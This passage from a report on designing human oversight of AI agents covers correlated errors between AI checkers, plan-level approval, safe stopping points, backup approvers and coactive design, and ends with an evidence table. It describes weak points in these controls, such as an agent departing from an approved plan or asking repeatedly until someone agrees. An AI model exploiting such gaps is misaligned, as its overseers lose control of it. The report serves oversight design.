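These drawbacks are easier to justify if the rule depends on what the agent is told to do. A company could require two people to approve an irreversible action but let either of them stop the agent. One malicious person could then halt useful work, but could not alone order the agent to destroy a database.

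### Automated checks that are really independent

An automated check can run at all hours, and in Anthropic's test a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But a second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on safety tasks, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases, both are wrong on 6.4% of cases at the higher correlation, 4.7% at the lower one, and 1% if their errors are independent.

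On those tasks, a person was therefore the more independent check, although the human answers came from committees of three working without AI. A company that replaces its human reviewer with a second model gets a check that is more available but less independent.

Simple technical limits can be more independent than either. A spending cap or a read-only account works the same way whatever the agent believes, and even a persuasive explanation can't change it. But such limits stop only harms someone foresaw, and they sometimes block legitimate work.

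Independence also depends on what information each reader sees. In another part of ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The AI could add a case for discussion but could not remove one, so a low score could not lead a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion. However, the radiologists save no reading time and have more cases to discuss.

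### Reviewing a plan instead of each action

Approval prompts are too frequent and contain too little information, and reviewing a whole plan addresses both problems. A person who reads that an agent will copy a database, test the copy and delete the original can see that the deletion is the risky step. They could easily miss the delete command if it appeared in its own prompt, among 50 others.

There is little direct evidence. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were good at recognising dangerous plans. Committees with AI help were better than unaided ones at recognising safe plans but worse at recognising dangerous ones. The help may have made people readier to call any plan safe, which is another reason to let them read a plan before they see an AI's opinion of it. The study did not compare reviewing a whole plan with approving its steps one at a time.

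Plan review fails if the agent departs from the approved plan. The software can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to what the plan covers. If the plan mentions changes to one folder, the software can block changes everywhere else until the user approves a new plan. The agent will then stop more often when it meets an unexpected problem, and an annoyed user may start approving vaguer plans.

### When nobody answers

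The AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, where appropriate, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The law leaves designers to work out which states are safe. Standing still is not always safe, as when Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights.

A designer can arrange the work so that the agent asks its questions at points where it can safely wait. In the database example, the agent can copy the data, check the copy and switch the website over before it asks whether to delete the original. If nobody answers until morning, the company pays for some extra storage. Before a step it cannot safely interrupt, such as the switch, the agent should confirm that someone is available.

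Falling back on people works only if enough people are available. When the AI in MASAI could not process an examination, the woman received the usual reading, which is a sensible rule for occasional failures. But the usual procedure needed 2.07 readings per woman, compared with 1.15 with AI support. If the AI stopped working for a whole day, the radiologists would have about 80% more reading to do, and a hospital that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload would not have enough radiologists to do it.

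The agent can also turn to a second authorised person. If two people are each unreachable 5% of the time, both are unreachable only 0.25% of the time, provided their absences are independent. But colleagues often share working hours, holidays and meetings. If half of each person's absences coincide with the other's for these reasons, both are unreachable about 2.6% of the time, roughly ten times as often. A backup in another time zone may therefore be more useful than a third colleague in the same office.

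Besides a password, the second person needs to know what the agent has done so far, what it is waiting for and which instructions the first person meant in an unusual way. They also need time to read this, just as a pilot who has been asleep needs time before taking the controls. If the first person has refused an action, that refusal should remain in force and be visible to the second, so that the agent can't keep asking until someone agrees.

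Each additional authorised person also adds another account that an attacker could steal. None of the experiments discussed here involved handing a working agent to a second person mid-task, so the case for this design is based on reasoning and on accidents in other fields.

### Finding the weak points in advance

Designers can look for these dependencies before they build anything. In coactive design, a method Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, designers break a job into steps and identify who can do each one and who could help. They then work out what each partner must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other for that help to work. If only one partner can do a step and nobody can help, that step is a single point of failure.

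Suppose an agent prepares invoices and a manager approves them. The analysis might show that a second manager has permission to approve invoices but cannot see why the agent has flagged one. This backup could not make a good decision about a flagged invoice until someone changed the display to show the agent's reasons.

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, and won. Operators controlled a simulated robot, and the competition was a demanding test of the finished system. However, it did not isolate the effect of the method, because the team may also have had better programmers or more practice.

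*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a related method that focuses on how exchanges between the partners can fail. Its example is an imaginary AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which to land aircraft. If the advice takes too long to understand, a busy controller may ignore it even when it is right, or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues trace each outcome to possible causes, such as advice that keeps changing when the data changes slightly. They have not tested whether teams that use the method build safer systems.

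The table shows how strong the evidence is that each design fixes the failure listed beside it. Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than supervising an agent.

| Failure | Design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One person has too much to review | AI sorts cases by risk | Strong in breast screening, from a large randomised trial |
| The AI decides cases that a person would judge better | Learning to defer | Moderate, from historical cases |
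| The reviewer follows a wrong verdict | Evidence without the verdict | Moderate for new raters, no clear benefit for practised ones |
| The reviewer agrees too quickly | Cognitive forcing | Mixed |
| The only approver is mistaken or malicious | Two people must approve | Weak, although EU law will require it for some systems |
| The AI misleads every reviewer | Checks made without seeing the AI's answer | Moderate in breast screening |
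| Prompts are too frequent and say too little | Review of whole plans | Weak, with no direct comparison with single approvals |
| Nobody answers | Safe stopping points and a second authorised person | Weak, from reasoning and accidents |
| Nobody has noticed a dependency | Coactive design and similar methods | Weak, from a competition and a worked example |
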